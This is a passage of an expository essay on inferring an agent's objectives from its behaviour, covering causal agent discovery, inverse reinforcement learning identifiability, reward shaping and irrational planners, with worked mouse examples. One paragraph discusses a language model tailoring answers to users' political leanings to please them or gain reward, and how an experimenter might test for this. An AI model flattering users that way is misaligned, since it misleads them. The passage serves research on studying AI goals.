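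The procedure can also fail to detect an agent. Someone might keep her promises only because other people trust those who do. Her actions then benefit her only through how others respond to her policy. In a case with this structure, the algorithm labels both the agent's decision and its utility as chance variables.

Systems that no longer learn are harder to judge. A thermostat keeps a room warm in all sorts of weather, so it passes tests like Sommerhoff's. But if someone rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, and the room would get colder. Kenton and colleagues therefore do not count the thermostat alone as an agent. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because its designers would have built it differently if they had known that the heater would cool the room. The two tests disagree because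 Sommerhoff varied the conditions that a system responds to, while Kenton and colleagues vary the effect of its response.

Kenton and colleagues take the same view of reinforcement learning. After training, the policy is normally frozen, and the system would follow a different policy only if someone retrained it. So in general they count the training process as an agent, but not the policy it produces. They admit that having to consider how a system came about may seem inconvenient, but they think it is an important insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

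Suppose that programmers train a simulated mouse on a floor without ice and reward it for getting cheese, which is always on the right. The policies "go right" and "go to wherever the cheese is" both succeed every time, so training could produce either.

An experimenter now applies the procedure to the training process. She moves the cheese permanently to the left and trains a new mouse, which learns to go left. She then makes the cheese independent of position, and the mice she trains don't care where they end up. She would get these results whichever policy the original training had produced, and in either case she would conclude that position was a means to cheese. The original mouse, however, will miss cheese placed on the left if it learnt the first policy and get it if it learnt the second. The procedure has correctly identified an end of the training process, but she can't predict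 from that end what the trained mouse will do.

If she applied the procedure to the trained mouse alone, she would find no decisions and no ends for either mouse, because a frozen policy does not respond to any mechanism intervention. She can still tell the two policies apart immediately by moving the cheese and watching. But she cannot find out whether the second mouse wants cheese for its own sake. Like Adler's mutant bacteria with galactose, it will keep going to the cheese after cheese has become worthless, whether cheese had been an end or a means.

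Cheese may not even be the end of the training process. The training program changes the mouse's policy according to a recorded reward, a number that normally depends on the cheese. If the experimenter made this number independent of the cheese, training would produce mice that ignored cheese. By the definition of a terminal edge, the recorded reward is then the end and cheese is a means to it. The result could change again if she included the programmers in the system, since they would probably notice the mice ignoring the cheese and repair the recording.

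| System under test | What adapts | End that the procedure would find |
|---|---|---|
| The trained mouse | Nothing | None |
| The mouse and its training process | The policy, through retraining | The recorded reward |
| The mouse, its training process and the programmers | The policy and the way rewards are recorded | The cheese, or whatever the programmers wanted it for |

These answers are compatible because they concern different systems. The second and third answers help explain why the mouse has its policy and predict what would happen if someone retrained it. But someone about to release a trained system into a new environment wants to know about that system, and if its policy is frozen, the procedure leaves its row of the table empty.

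### Systems that adapt as they go

A system can adapt without any change to its program. In an appendix, Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among several options and receives a reward each time. Its policy in the second round depends on what happened in the first, though its code stays the same. When they combine the rounds into one graph, the graph has a terminal edge from the reward's mechanism to the policy, so the program counts as an agent with reward as its end.

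A program like this could control the mouse on the ice. It might try each direction 100 times, then always choose whichever had produced more cheese. On the original ice, going right would produce cheese about 70 times and going left about 30, so the program would settle on right. If the experimenter had reversed the slipping before the program started, it would settle on left. If we define the policy as the direction the mouse currently favours, the policy adapts, and the procedure can find out what it adapts for. But if we define the policy as the whole program, a fixed rule that takes everything the mouse has experienced and returns its next move, the policy never adapts.

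In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this is true of adaptation in general. A policy that maps each situation to an action changes its output whenever the situation changes, but always gives the same output for the same input, so whether it is adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour one decides to count. They make the same claim about three other conditions commonly set for agency: a boundary between the system and its environment, being the source of its own actions, and having a goal. For the source of actions, they cite the dependence on chosen variables in *Discovering Agents*. They call the choices needed to decide all four conditions a reference frame, and conclude that nobody can measure agency without one.

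They also call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. Someone who wants to predict the mouse's next thousand moves has a good reason to treat its favoured direction as the policy, because that is the part that may change. Abel and colleagues suggest that one could choose among frames by how well each predicts or explains, but leave the details to future research.

The choice of frame matters a great deal for language models. Developers usually fix a model's weights when they release it, which makes it look like a frozen policy, but it can still use new information in its prompt. In *agency from a causal perspective*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree. They borrow Dennett's classification, in which agents adapt by evolution, experience, planning or learning from others, and place language models in the last group because people can teach them things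 in a prompt. They propose mechanism interventions at different timescales to measure how quickly and how well a system adapts at each.

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science (2026)* distinguishes between executing a policy and generating one. Its example of execution is a Kubernetes operator, a program that compares the state of running software with the state its developers specified and applies a known series of corrections. At the other extreme, a system works out what to do as it runs, using its goals, observations, memory and available tools. Such a system has no policy for a situation until it meets that situation, so verifying it requires examining whatever generates its policies.

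An experimenter can run a test on such systems that she could not run on the frozen mouse. Within one session, she could let a language model discover that the ice has reversed and check that it compensates. She could then let it discover that the cheese no longer depends on position, reverse the ice again and see whether it still compensates. Because this requires no retraining, the result would concern the trained model itself. If the model still compensated, she would need to rule out that it had failed to notice the change to the cheese.

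An experimenter cannot break some causal links within a session. MacDermott and colleagues mention a language model that adapts its answers to the user's political leanings, and they suggest that its goal might be to please the user or to get more reward. To tell these apart, an experimenter would have to make reward independent of pleasing users and see whether the model still adapted its answers. But reward of this kind normally exists only during training. If she retrains the model without the link, she learns about the training process. If she instead tells the model that flattery no longer earns reward, she learns how it responds to being told so. If it kept adapting its answers, its goal might be to please users, or it might have a habit that it cannot change within a conversation.

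Language models also take many of their goals from instructions. If a user tells a model to fetch the cheese, the procedure may well label cheese as its end in that session, and bread in the next if the user asks for bread. Including the instruction as a variable lets us instead describe the model as having the same end both times, which is to do what the user asked. For systems that take instructions, the 2024 paper on measuring goal-directedness similarly recommends including the instruction among the variables that the system may be pursuing. To test whether following the instruction is itself an end or a means to something else, an experimenter would then have to choose which link to break.

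## Recovering a reward function from choices in many environments

A causal graph can show that a mouse cares whether it gets cheese, but not how much bread would make up for losing the cheese. Researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to try to infer such quantities from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and produces a policy, while inverse reinforcement learning starts with the policy and tries to recover the reward function.

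In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) studied this problem in Markov decision processes, which are models with a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability of moving to each state after each action. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's worth by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total of discounted rewards.

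Suppose a mouse lives in three rooms in a row, the first with cheese, the second with bread and the third empty. At each step it stays where it is or moves to a neighbouring room, and it receives the reward of the room it ends up in. It always walks to the cheese and stays there. Let *c*, *b* and *e* be the rewards for the cheese, bread and empty rooms, with γ = 0.5. From the empty room, walking to the cheese earns *b* + *c*/2 + *c*/4 + …, which comes to *b* + *c*. Waiting one step first earns *e* + (*b* + *c*)/2. So the mouse's policy can be optimal only if *e* is at most (*b* + *c*)/2. Checking its other options in the same way adds only the condition that *b* is at most *c*. Very different reward functions meet both conditions:

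| Cheese | Bread | Empty room | What the mouse would be like |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Wants only cheese |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0 | Likes bread nearly as much |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | Prefers the empty room to bread, which it passes only to reach the cheese |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Does not care where it is |

Watching the mouse for longer in these rooms would not help, because all four rewards already fit everything it does there.

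### An experimenter who can build any environment

Amin and Singh let the experimenter change the environment and observe the agent again. In one of their examples, an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a square *x*. It may be rewarded only at *x*, or it may also get a smaller reward at another square, *y*, and pass through *y* whenever doing so adds no steps. By moving the walls, the experimenter can tell these explanations apart and also measure the smaller reward. In one maze, the agent goes to *y* instead if *x* is at least eleven steps away and *y* is at most four. If rewards lose a fifth of their value with each step, and no other square gives a reward, *y* must be worth at least 0.8⁷ of *x*, or about 21 per cent.

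The strongest result assumes an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities however she likes. The reward function must assign one number to each state, which the agent receives on arriving there regardless of how it got there. This excludes the trivial objective of acting exactly as the agent acts, unless the states record its actions. The agent must also behave optimally in every environment, and the experimenter must see its whole policy.

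She first finds the best and worst states with a knockout tournament. She pairs off the states and lets the agent stay in one state of each pair or move to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates. She can then measure the remaining states with gambles.

Suppose cheese has turned out best and the empty room worst, and she sets their rewards at 1 and 0. The mouse starts with the bread. It can keep the bread for good, or take a gamble that puts it in the cheese room for good with probability *p* and in the empty room for good otherwise. The gamble is worth *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*. The mouse should therefore keep the bread when *p* is below the bread's reward and gamble when *p* is above it. If the bread's reward is really 0.3, which the experimenter does not know, she can halve the remaining range each time:

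| Chance of cheese in the gamble | Mouse's choice | Bread's reward must lie between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gamble | 0 and 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Keep the bread | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 0.375 | Gamble | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Gamble | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 0.2813 | Keep the bread | 0.2813 and 0.3125 |
| 0.2969 | Keep the bread | 0.2969 and 0.3125 |
| 0.3047 | Gamble | 0.2969 and 0.3047 |

Seven choices have located the reward to within 1/128. A single environment can offer a different gamble in every state, so she can measure many states at once. With 100 states, she would need seven experiments to find the best state, seven to find the worst, and seven to measure the other 98, for a total of 21. In general, the number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the error she will accept.

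The same gamble helps prove the opening argument's first premise, that rival objectives recommend different behaviour somewhere. If one candidate assigns bread a value of 0.3 and another assigns it 0.4, a choice between bread and a 0.35 chance of cheese separates them. Amin and Singh show that any two reward functions of this form disagree in some environment unless they differ only in their zero point and unit.

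The mouse's choices can't determine the zero point or scale of its rewards, because both cancel out of the formula for when it switches. If the rewards for cheese, bread and the empty room are *c*, *b* and *e*, the mouse switches when *p* = (*b* − *e*)/(*c* − *e*). Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change this fraction. The zero point is undetermined only because the mouse collects some room's reward at every step, whatever it does. If it could end the session and collect nothing afterwards, adding 1 to every room's reward would give it a reason to stay.

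The unit of reward can also be determined. In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) consider a person who pursues both her own unknown rewards and a known reward that comes with each task. An experimenter who can vary the task reward can find how much of it exactly offsets a state the person dislikes, which measures the dislike in known units. Only the zero point then remains undetermined. This assumes that the person adds the task reward to her own rewards without reweighting it.

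Few experimenters can rearrange an environment so freely. Amin and Singh therefore simulated an experimenter who could only build walls in a grid of 100 squares. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. With a single maze, the best method they tried misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5. After 25 mazes chosen to rule out as many reward functions as possible, the largest error averaged about 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two ways of choosing mazes at random. The selection of mazes therefore mattered, but the simulated agent always acted optimally, so everything it did was reliable evidence about its reward function.

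Amin and colleagues also study a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It must act for a person in whatever tasks arise, and it sees the correct behaviour only after a serious mistake. It may never identify the person's reward function, because the same task might keep recurring. But it can limit its serious mistakes by acting on a reward function from the middle of the range that remains possible, because each mistake then rules out about half of that range. The number of serious mistakes grows at most in proportion to *d*² log(*d*/ε), whichever tasks it faces.

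### Two environments and noisy choices

Two environments can be enough to recover an agent's reward function if its choices are noisy in a known way. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume that an agent takes each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/λ), where *Q* is the action's immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and λ sets the amount of noise. With λ = 1, an agent choosing between two actions takes the better one 73 per cent of the time if it is better by one unit, and 88 per cent if by two. An observer can therefore infer how strongly the agent prefers an action from how often it takes it, whereas an optimal agent's choice shows only which action it prefers.

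Choice frequencies in a single environment don't fully determine the rewards. Cao and colleagues allow a separate reward for each action in each state, so an environment with 100 states and four actions has 400 unknown rewards. The frequencies provide only 300 independent facts, because the four in each state must sum to one. The 100 missing numbers are the value of being in each state. A mouse that often turns left may like turning left or may like where the turn leads, and *Q* combines the two.

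A second environment, where the actions lead to different outcomes but the rewards are unchanged, can separate reward functions that fit the first equally well. A wrong reward function now goes undetected only if it predicts the right choices in both environments. Cao and colleagues call two environments "value-distinguishing" if the only reward functions that do so differ from the true one by a constant added to every reward. One candidate that fits a single environment gives each action a reward of λ times the logarithm of its frequency there, which is the trivial objective in another form. It predicts the same frequencies in the second environment, so any change in the observed frequencies rules it out.

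*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an observer a way to check this condition. The observer arranges the transition probabilities and discount factors of the two environments in a matrix and counts its independent columns. The condition requires one fewer than twice the number of states, which is 199 for a grid of 100 squares. In the paper's simulation, two such grids met the condition even though they differed only in how often a random step replaced the agent's move, 20 per cent of the time in one and 40 per cent in the other. Two agents with different discount factors in the same grid also met it. But if the two environments are too similar, small errors in the measured frequencies can cause large errors in the recovered rewards.

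The result also depends on the assumption about noise. A mouse that cared about nothing would choose all its actions equally often, so any steady preference would rule out indifference. No series of experiments can rule it out for Amin and Singh's agent. The assumed noise level also sets the scale of the recovered rewards, so an observer who assumes half the true λ will recover rewards half as large. Neither conclusion is reliable unless the agent chooses this way. Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the model exactly, but they extend their results to a wider family of noise models.

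However many environments an observer sees, an agent's choices will not reveal a reward for something it cannot affect in any of them. Suppose the mouse enjoys rain. If it cannot affect the weather, every policy brings it the same amount of rain, so its enjoyment never affects what it does. Rolland and colleagues prove that observing any number of agents is not enough to identify the reward function if some variable evolves independently of everything the agents do. Amin and Singh's experimenter avoids the problem because she can build a room in which a lever makes it rain.

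Such hidden rewards need not prevent good predictions. Rolland and colleagues simulated agents on a grid where wind pushed them in directions that varied independently of their moves. They recovered a reward function from four agents, each in a grid with a different wind pattern. It was visibly wrong, but it produced the right policy under a new wind pattern. They also show that all the reward functions that fit the observed environments predict correctly in a new one if and only if observing an agent there would rule out none of them.

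A third simulation concerned a firm that invests while its productivity fluctuates for reasons beyond its control. Two versions of the firm's environment gave only 552 of the 799 independent columns needed, so the reward function was not identifiable. The candidate reward functions nevertheless all implied the same behavior in a third version with much larger fluctuations. When Rolland and colleagues assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing capital and new investment, they recovered the weights exactly. As in the opening argument, restricting the candidates singled one out, and the restriction came from knowledge of firms, not from the firm's choices.

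### Rewards for transitions

A reward can also depend on the whole transition, meaning the state the agent leaves, its action and the state it reaches. A reward function of this kind can be changed in a way that varying the transition probabilities cannot reveal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied such changes in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* because engineers often add rewards to help a system learn, and badly chosen ones can teach it the wrong behaviour.

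Give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s′*, add γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) to its reward. Along a path *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, the discounted additions are

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The first bracket contains γΦ(*s*₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(*s*₁), so the two cancel, and the same happens between each bracket and the next. After *n* steps only γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀) remains, and its first term shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Over an endless path the additions sum to −Φ(*s*₀), which depends only on where the agent started. This holds for every path, so it holds for any average over paths, whatever the transition probabilities. All policies from the same starting point gain or lose the same amount, so the best policy remains the best.

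For the mouse, let the potentials be 8 for the cheese room, 4 for the bread room and 0 for the empty room, with γ = 0.5. The additions are:

| From | To cheese | To bread | To the empty room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | −4 | −6 | −8 |
| Bread | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Empty room | 4 | 2 | 0 |

A mouse that starts with the bread and stays there receives −2 − 1 − 0.5 − …, which is −4. If it goes to the empty room and stays there, it receives −4 at once and nothing afterwards. If it goes to the cheese and stays there, it receives 0 − 2 − 1 − 0.5 − …, which is also −4.

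Ng and colleagues also prove that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless one knows more about the environment. For example, a bonus of 4 for entering the bread room, with no penalty for leaving it, could make the mouse run in and out forever.

Amin and Singh's result does not conflict with this, because their rewards depend only on the state the agent reaches. The additions also depend on the state it leaves, unless every state has the same potential, in which case they reduce to a constant that only shifts the reward's arbitrary zero point. Cao and colleagues' two environments can expose the additions for a similar reason. The average addition over an action's possible next states changes with the transition probabilities, so a single reward function of state and action cannot include the additions in both environments. How much behaviour can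 reveal about a reward therefore depends on what the observer assumes the reward can depend on.

### Which other changes stay hidden

Skalse and colleagues classify the changes to a reward function that leave various kinds of evidence the same. One such change moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average reward. Suppose a mouse on ice chooses right and lands there with probability 0.75, otherwise slipping to the left. A reward of 3 for either landing averages 3, and so does a reward of 7 for landing on the right and −9 for landing on the left (0.75 × 7 − 0.25 × 9 = 3). No choice on this ice can distinguish the two reward functions. But if the experimenter changes the ice so that choosing right lands the mouse on the right with probability 0.25, the first average remains 3 while the second becomes −5.

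Replacing the −9 with another number could have produced any average on the new ice. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a state and action have different transition probabilities in two environments, then for any chosen average, some reward function fits the first environment perfectly and gives that average for that state and action in the second. So a reward function learnt in one environment, even from unlimited data, is not guaranteed to be correct in the other. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the state reached. It applies to a reward learnt in a single environment, and Skalse and colleagues suggest observing several to reduce the ambiguity.

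The main kinds of hidden change, and some evidence that could reveal them, are:

| Change to the reward function | Evidence that could reveal it |
|---|---|
| Multiplying every reward by the same positive number | Choices with a known amount of noise, or a known reward to compare with |
| Moving reward between the possible results of an action | Different transition probabilities |
| Making inferior actions slightly better or worse, but still inferior | Noisy choices, or an environment without the best action |
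| Changing rewards for transitions that never occur | An environment in which they occur |
| Adding differences in potential | A different discount factor |

The last row needs explaining because the additions cancel only if the agent's discount factor matches the one used to calculate them. Suppose the mouse's ordinary rewards are 1 for cheese, 0.3 for bread and 0 for the empty room. The table compares three plans for a mouse that starts with the bread. The "shaped" rewards include the additions calculated above for γ = 0.5.

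| Plan | Ordinary, γ = 0.5 | Shaped, γ = 0.5 | Ordinary, γ = 0.9 | Shaped, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the cheese and stay | 2 | −2 | 10 | −26 |
| Stay with the bread | 0.6 | −3.4 | 3 | −17 |
| Go to the empty room and stay | 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |

With a discount factor of 0.5, every plan loses exactly 4, and the mouse goes to the cheese under either reward function. With 0.9, the mouse with ordinary rewards still goes to the cheese, but the mouse with shaped rewards prefers the empty room.

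### One objective or two?

The ordinary and shaped rewards can arguably be regarded as one objective written in two ways, as a company can record the same sale when the customer orders or when she pays. From any given starting point, their totals differ by a constant, so they rank all possible futures, and all gambles between futures, in the same order. Amin and colleagues write that ambiguity which cannot affect behaviour in any task is "of no real consequence". They were referring only to the zero point, but the reasoning also covers potentials, as long as the discount factor stays the same.

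However, the equivalence holds for optimal policies, and a system that is still learning does not yet have one. Engineers add shaped rewards because they change how a system behaves while it learns. Two mice could explore the rooms quite differently and still end up with the same optimal policy.

Skalse and colleagues give another reason to treat the ordinary and shaped rewards as different objectives. They consider a person who compares short pieces of a path, making errors at a known rate. With enough comparisons, her answers determine the reward of every possible transition, so adding potentials would change her answers. With the ordinary rewards, she would usually choose one step of staying with the cheese, which gives 1, over one step of staying in the empty room, which gives 0. With the shaped rewards, she would usually choose the empty room, because staying there still gives 0 but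 staying with the cheese gives −3. Someone who thinks there is only one objective could reply that nobody ever receives one step by itself, and that if her answer decided where she went next, she would consider the whole future and the difference would disappear.

Whether the ordinary and shaped versions are different objectives seems to depend on whether the discount factor is part of the objective. If it is, the two versions rank every future the same way, and there is little reason to call them different for an agent that acts optimally. If the discount factor instead describes the system's patience, a separate trait that might change while the objective stays the same, they are different objectives that rank futures the same way at one level of patience. The second view is more useful to someone who expects the system's patience to change, though she may be unable to change it herself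 to test her prediction.

### States that nobody listed

Amin and Singh's experimenter can choose any transition probabilities, but she has to fix the list of states in advance. Her results for the mouse are three numbers, one for each room. If someone adds a fourth room containing chocolate, she can't predict from those numbers what the mouse will do. She would need new evidence from more gambles to measure how much the mouse values the chocolate. Skalse and colleagues similarly warn that when someone applies a reward learnt in one environment to another with very different reachable states, the reward mostly reflects the learning method's assumptions.

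She also decides what counts as the same state. If "the cheese room" covers both real cheese and a wax copy with the same smell, she has one reward value for both, and the experiments cannot show which of them accounts for it.

An observer can extend the results to new states by assuming, as Rolland and colleagues did for the firm, that rewards depend on a few measurable features. She might describe each room by the fat and salt in its food. If the bread had 30 per cent as much of both as the cheese, either fat alone or salt alone could explain the values of 1, 0.3 and 0. Unsalted chocolate is high in fat, so the mouse should like it if fat explains the values and ignore it if salt does. Gambles among the original three rooms could not have distinguished these explanations, because both imply the same three values.

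## Mistaken beliefs and imperfect choices

An observer can infer a system's objective from its choices only if she knows how it chooses. The methods for finding ends in a causal graph and for recovering rewards assumed that the system always takes the best option, or at least chooses with a known amount of noise. People do neither reliably, and their mistakes often follow a pattern. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. They ask what behaviour can show about an agent's reward function when nobody knows how rational the agent is.

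Armstrong and Mindermann divide the agent into a reward function, *R*, and a planner, *p*. The planner takes any reward function and returns a policy, so the agent follows the policy *p(R)*. The planner contains all the agent's skill and biases. An observer sees only the policy, and a planner and reward function fit that policy if together they produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task easier by assuming that she already knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise.

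Even then, every reward function fits, because some planner returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives. Suppose a mouse heads for cheese in every environment where it can get some. Here are three explanations:

| Planner | Reward for cheese | Reward for anything else |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the plan with the highest total reward | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses the plan with the lowest total reward | −1 | 0 |
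| Heads for cheese whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 |

The second mouse hates cheese and always does what is worst for itself. The third has no preferences and follows a fixed rule. If an experimenter moves the cheese or reverses the ice, all three mice respond identically because they share the same complete policy. Offering them gambles doesn't distinguish them either. The seven choices put the value of bread at about 0.3, on a scale where an empty room is 0 and cheese is 1. If the observer assumed that the mouse was choosing the worst option, the same choices would put bread at about −0.3, with an empty room at 0 and cheese at −1.

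The same reversal works for any agent. For every planner *p*, there is a planner −*p* that produces, for each reward function, the policy *p* would produce for its negative. Applying −*p* to −*R* therefore gives the same policy as applying *p* to *R*, because the two sign changes cancel.

Armstrong and Mindermann add a third kind of ambiguity to Amin and Singh's representational and experimental ambiguity. It can remain after any number of experiments, and it has practical consequences. Suppose an assistant has to act for someone whose reward function it doesn't know. Its regret is how far it falls short of the best available policy. A result they take from Tom Everitt and others shows that, whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

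The opening argument's first premise is true here, since wanting cheese and hating cheese call for different behaviour almost everywhere. The third premise, that behaviour shows the objective and not an error, fails. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about telling a person's mistakes from the rule she means to follow.

### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest planner and reward function that fit a system's behavior does not exclude strange pairs. They measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. One strange pair describes a mouse that eats cheese as hating cheese and always acting against its own preferences, which seems less simple than a mouse that wants cheese and gets it.

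The proof has two steps. First, any pair that fits can generate the policy with one short extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Second, a few short instructions turn the policy into a strange pair, such as a flat reward function with a planner that ignores rewards and follows the policy. The strange pair is therefore also at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair.

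This undermines the earlier argument that "win the game" is much shorter than a list of a chess program's moves. The list has a short description too, because a program can generate it by searching for winning moves. Suppose the search method takes 1,000 bits to describe and the aim of winning takes 100. With made-up but plausible costs for the extra instructions, the comparison might be:

| Explanation of the moves | Length in bits |
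|---|---|
| Searches well and wants to win | 1,100 |
| Searches for the worst result and wants to lose | 1,110 |
| Has no preferences and follows a rule that generates these moves | 1,130 |

The ten-bit difference between the two explanations depends on the programming language. If each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, ten bits make the first explanation about a thousand times as probable as the second. But in a language designed for minimising costs, the second explanation could be the shorter one. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that someone could even invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character, and that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. They argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

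They also argue, but do not prove, that for people the sensible explanation is considerably more complex than the strange ones. It would have to specify the strength of every bias, including why irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also need a standard of rationality, which people disagree about. In one study, participants differed on which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. The argument is less convincing for a chess program whose code consists of a search method and a scoring rule, since those two parts may well be the shortest description of its moves. Even then, the reversed explanation would be almost as short.

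Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about which rewards are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behaviour, which they call normative assumptions. People often agree about one another's mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

### If steering means succeeding

A defender of the counterfactual test could reply that it was only meant to identify what a system steers toward, not its planner. A system steers toward cheese if it acts so that it gets cheese across a range of circumstances, and all three mice do that. If a system's objective is what it steers toward, the second mouse's objective is cheese by definition, and calling it a cheese-hater adds nothing. Engineers already treat minimising a cost and maximising a reward as the same task.

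This works well for systems that succeed, and it is enough to predict what the three mice will do, but it gives the wrong answer for systems that fail. By this standard, if Tugby's bird of prey only ever wounds its victims, it steers toward wounding them. A beginner who loses every game of chess to a strong program may have no objective by the same standard. She never wins, and she isn't steering toward a loss, because almost any other moves would also have lost. In both cases we would normally say that the system is trying to do something and is bad at it.

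On the forum LessWrong, adamShimi (2020), in *Focus*, makes this point with two programs that play Go. AlphaGo consistently loses to the stronger AlphaZero, but it is still playing to win. The post proposes measuring a system's focus on a goal separately from its competence at reaching it:

1. Treat the goal as a set of states, and give a reward of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere.
2. Collect the policies that reinforcement learning could produce from this reward, including those from the middle of training.
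3. Find the policy in the collection that is closest to the system's own, for example by counting the situations in which the two choose different actions. The closer it is, the greater the system's focus.

A beginner who plays exactly as a half-trained program would has the highest possible focus on winning, even if she never wins.

It is hard to decide how much training a policy needs before it belongs in the collection. If none is necessary, every policy belongs, because training could have started from any of them. adamShimi tentatively suggests that training should have updated the program's estimate for every state at least once. Rohin Shah objected that this penalises ignorance. Suppose someone who likes sweet things tries an unfamiliar fruit and finds it bitter. A program that had already learnt about every fruit would have left it alone, so her bite would count against her focus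 on sweetness. Requiring less training would avoid this, but early in training, a program learning to win and a program learning to lose play much alike. A sufficiently bad player could therefore count as equally focused on winning and losing.

Several goals can also tie for the highest focus. In a comment on the post, Joe Collman argued that a system that fetches bananas should not count as fully focused on "fetch bananas or win at chess". He suggested measuring focus in many environments and using the lowest result. An environment with no bananas and an easy checkmate would distinguish this goal from "fetch bananas". His suggestion brings perturbations back into the test, but compares the system with half-trained policies instead of perfect ones.

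Another commenter, xuan, described a method that models a system as a planner with limited computing time. The planner searches part of the way, acts on the most promising partial plan and then searches again. Its effort is how long it searches, and its competence is how well it judges partial plans. In experiments, the method inferred goals accurately even from attempts that failed or required backtracking.

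Both approaches assume that the system makes only certain kinds of mistake. Reinforcement learning does not normally train a program to avoid its reward, and xuan's planners do not search for the worst plan. These are normative assumptions in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. They seem good, but an observer could not learn them from the behaviour she is trying to explain.

### Trading belief against value

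The person who ate the bitter fruit chose sensibly given what she believed. False beliefs create a separate problem, because they can make one objective look like another even when the observer knows the system maximises its expected utility.

Suppose a mouse must pull one of two levers each evening. The left lever delivers a piece of cheese if the night is cold, and the right lever delivers the same cheese if the night is warm. The mouse pulls the left lever. It might think cold and warm nights are equally likely but value cheese twice as much when it is cold, or it might value cheese equally on all nights but think cold nights are twice as likely as warm ones.

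| | Chance of cold | Value of cheese if cold | Value if warm | Expected value of left lever | Expected value of right lever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mouse | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Second mouse | 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Changing the amount of cheese will not distinguish the two mice. If the left lever delivers *x* pieces and the right lever *y*, and value is proportional to the amount, both mice compare *x* with 0.5*y*. An agent's choices here depend only on each probability multiplied by the corresponding value, so an observer can double a probability and halve the corresponding value without changing any prediction, provided she rescales the other probabilities and values to match.

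An experimenter can find out which mouse she has by controlling what it believes. She could heat or cool the room so that each night has a 60 per cent chance of being warm, and let the mouse learn this. For the first mouse, the left lever is now worth 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and the right lever 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so it still pulls the left. For the second, the left is worth 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.6 and the right 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so it switches. If she gradually raised the chance of a warm night, the second mouse would switch once the chance passed 1/2, and the first once it passed 2/3.

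Levine (2026) explains in *Math for AI Safety* that the same procedure can work in reverse. An observer who knows an agent's utility function can infer its beliefs from the probabilities at which it switches. In a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, the experimenter does this for many interventions, tells the agent each time which one is in force, and recovers a causal model of everything in the environment that affects the utility. The agent need not be perfect, because the error in the model shrinks to zero as the agent's regret does. But Levine notes that without further assumptions, nobody can recover both the goal and the model from behaviour alone.

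The result also concerns the model that competent behaviour implies, which the agent may not use. *General agents contain world models* (2025), a companion paper, includes a similar caution. It proves that the policy of a sufficiently general agent encodes a model of its environment, but not that the agent uses this model to plan.

How far an experimenter can control a system's beliefs depends on the system. She can teach a mouse the frequency of warm nights by repeating them often enough. Some programs store their probabilities explicitly, so a programmer can set them directly. The experimenter can tell a person or a language model what the probability is, but they may not believe her. If the second mouse could understand an announcement that 60 per cent of nights would be warm but did not believe it, it would keep pulling the left lever and behave exactly like the first mouse. For events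 that nobody can repeat or control, such as a war, the experimenter can only offer evidence and estimate how the system will interpret it.

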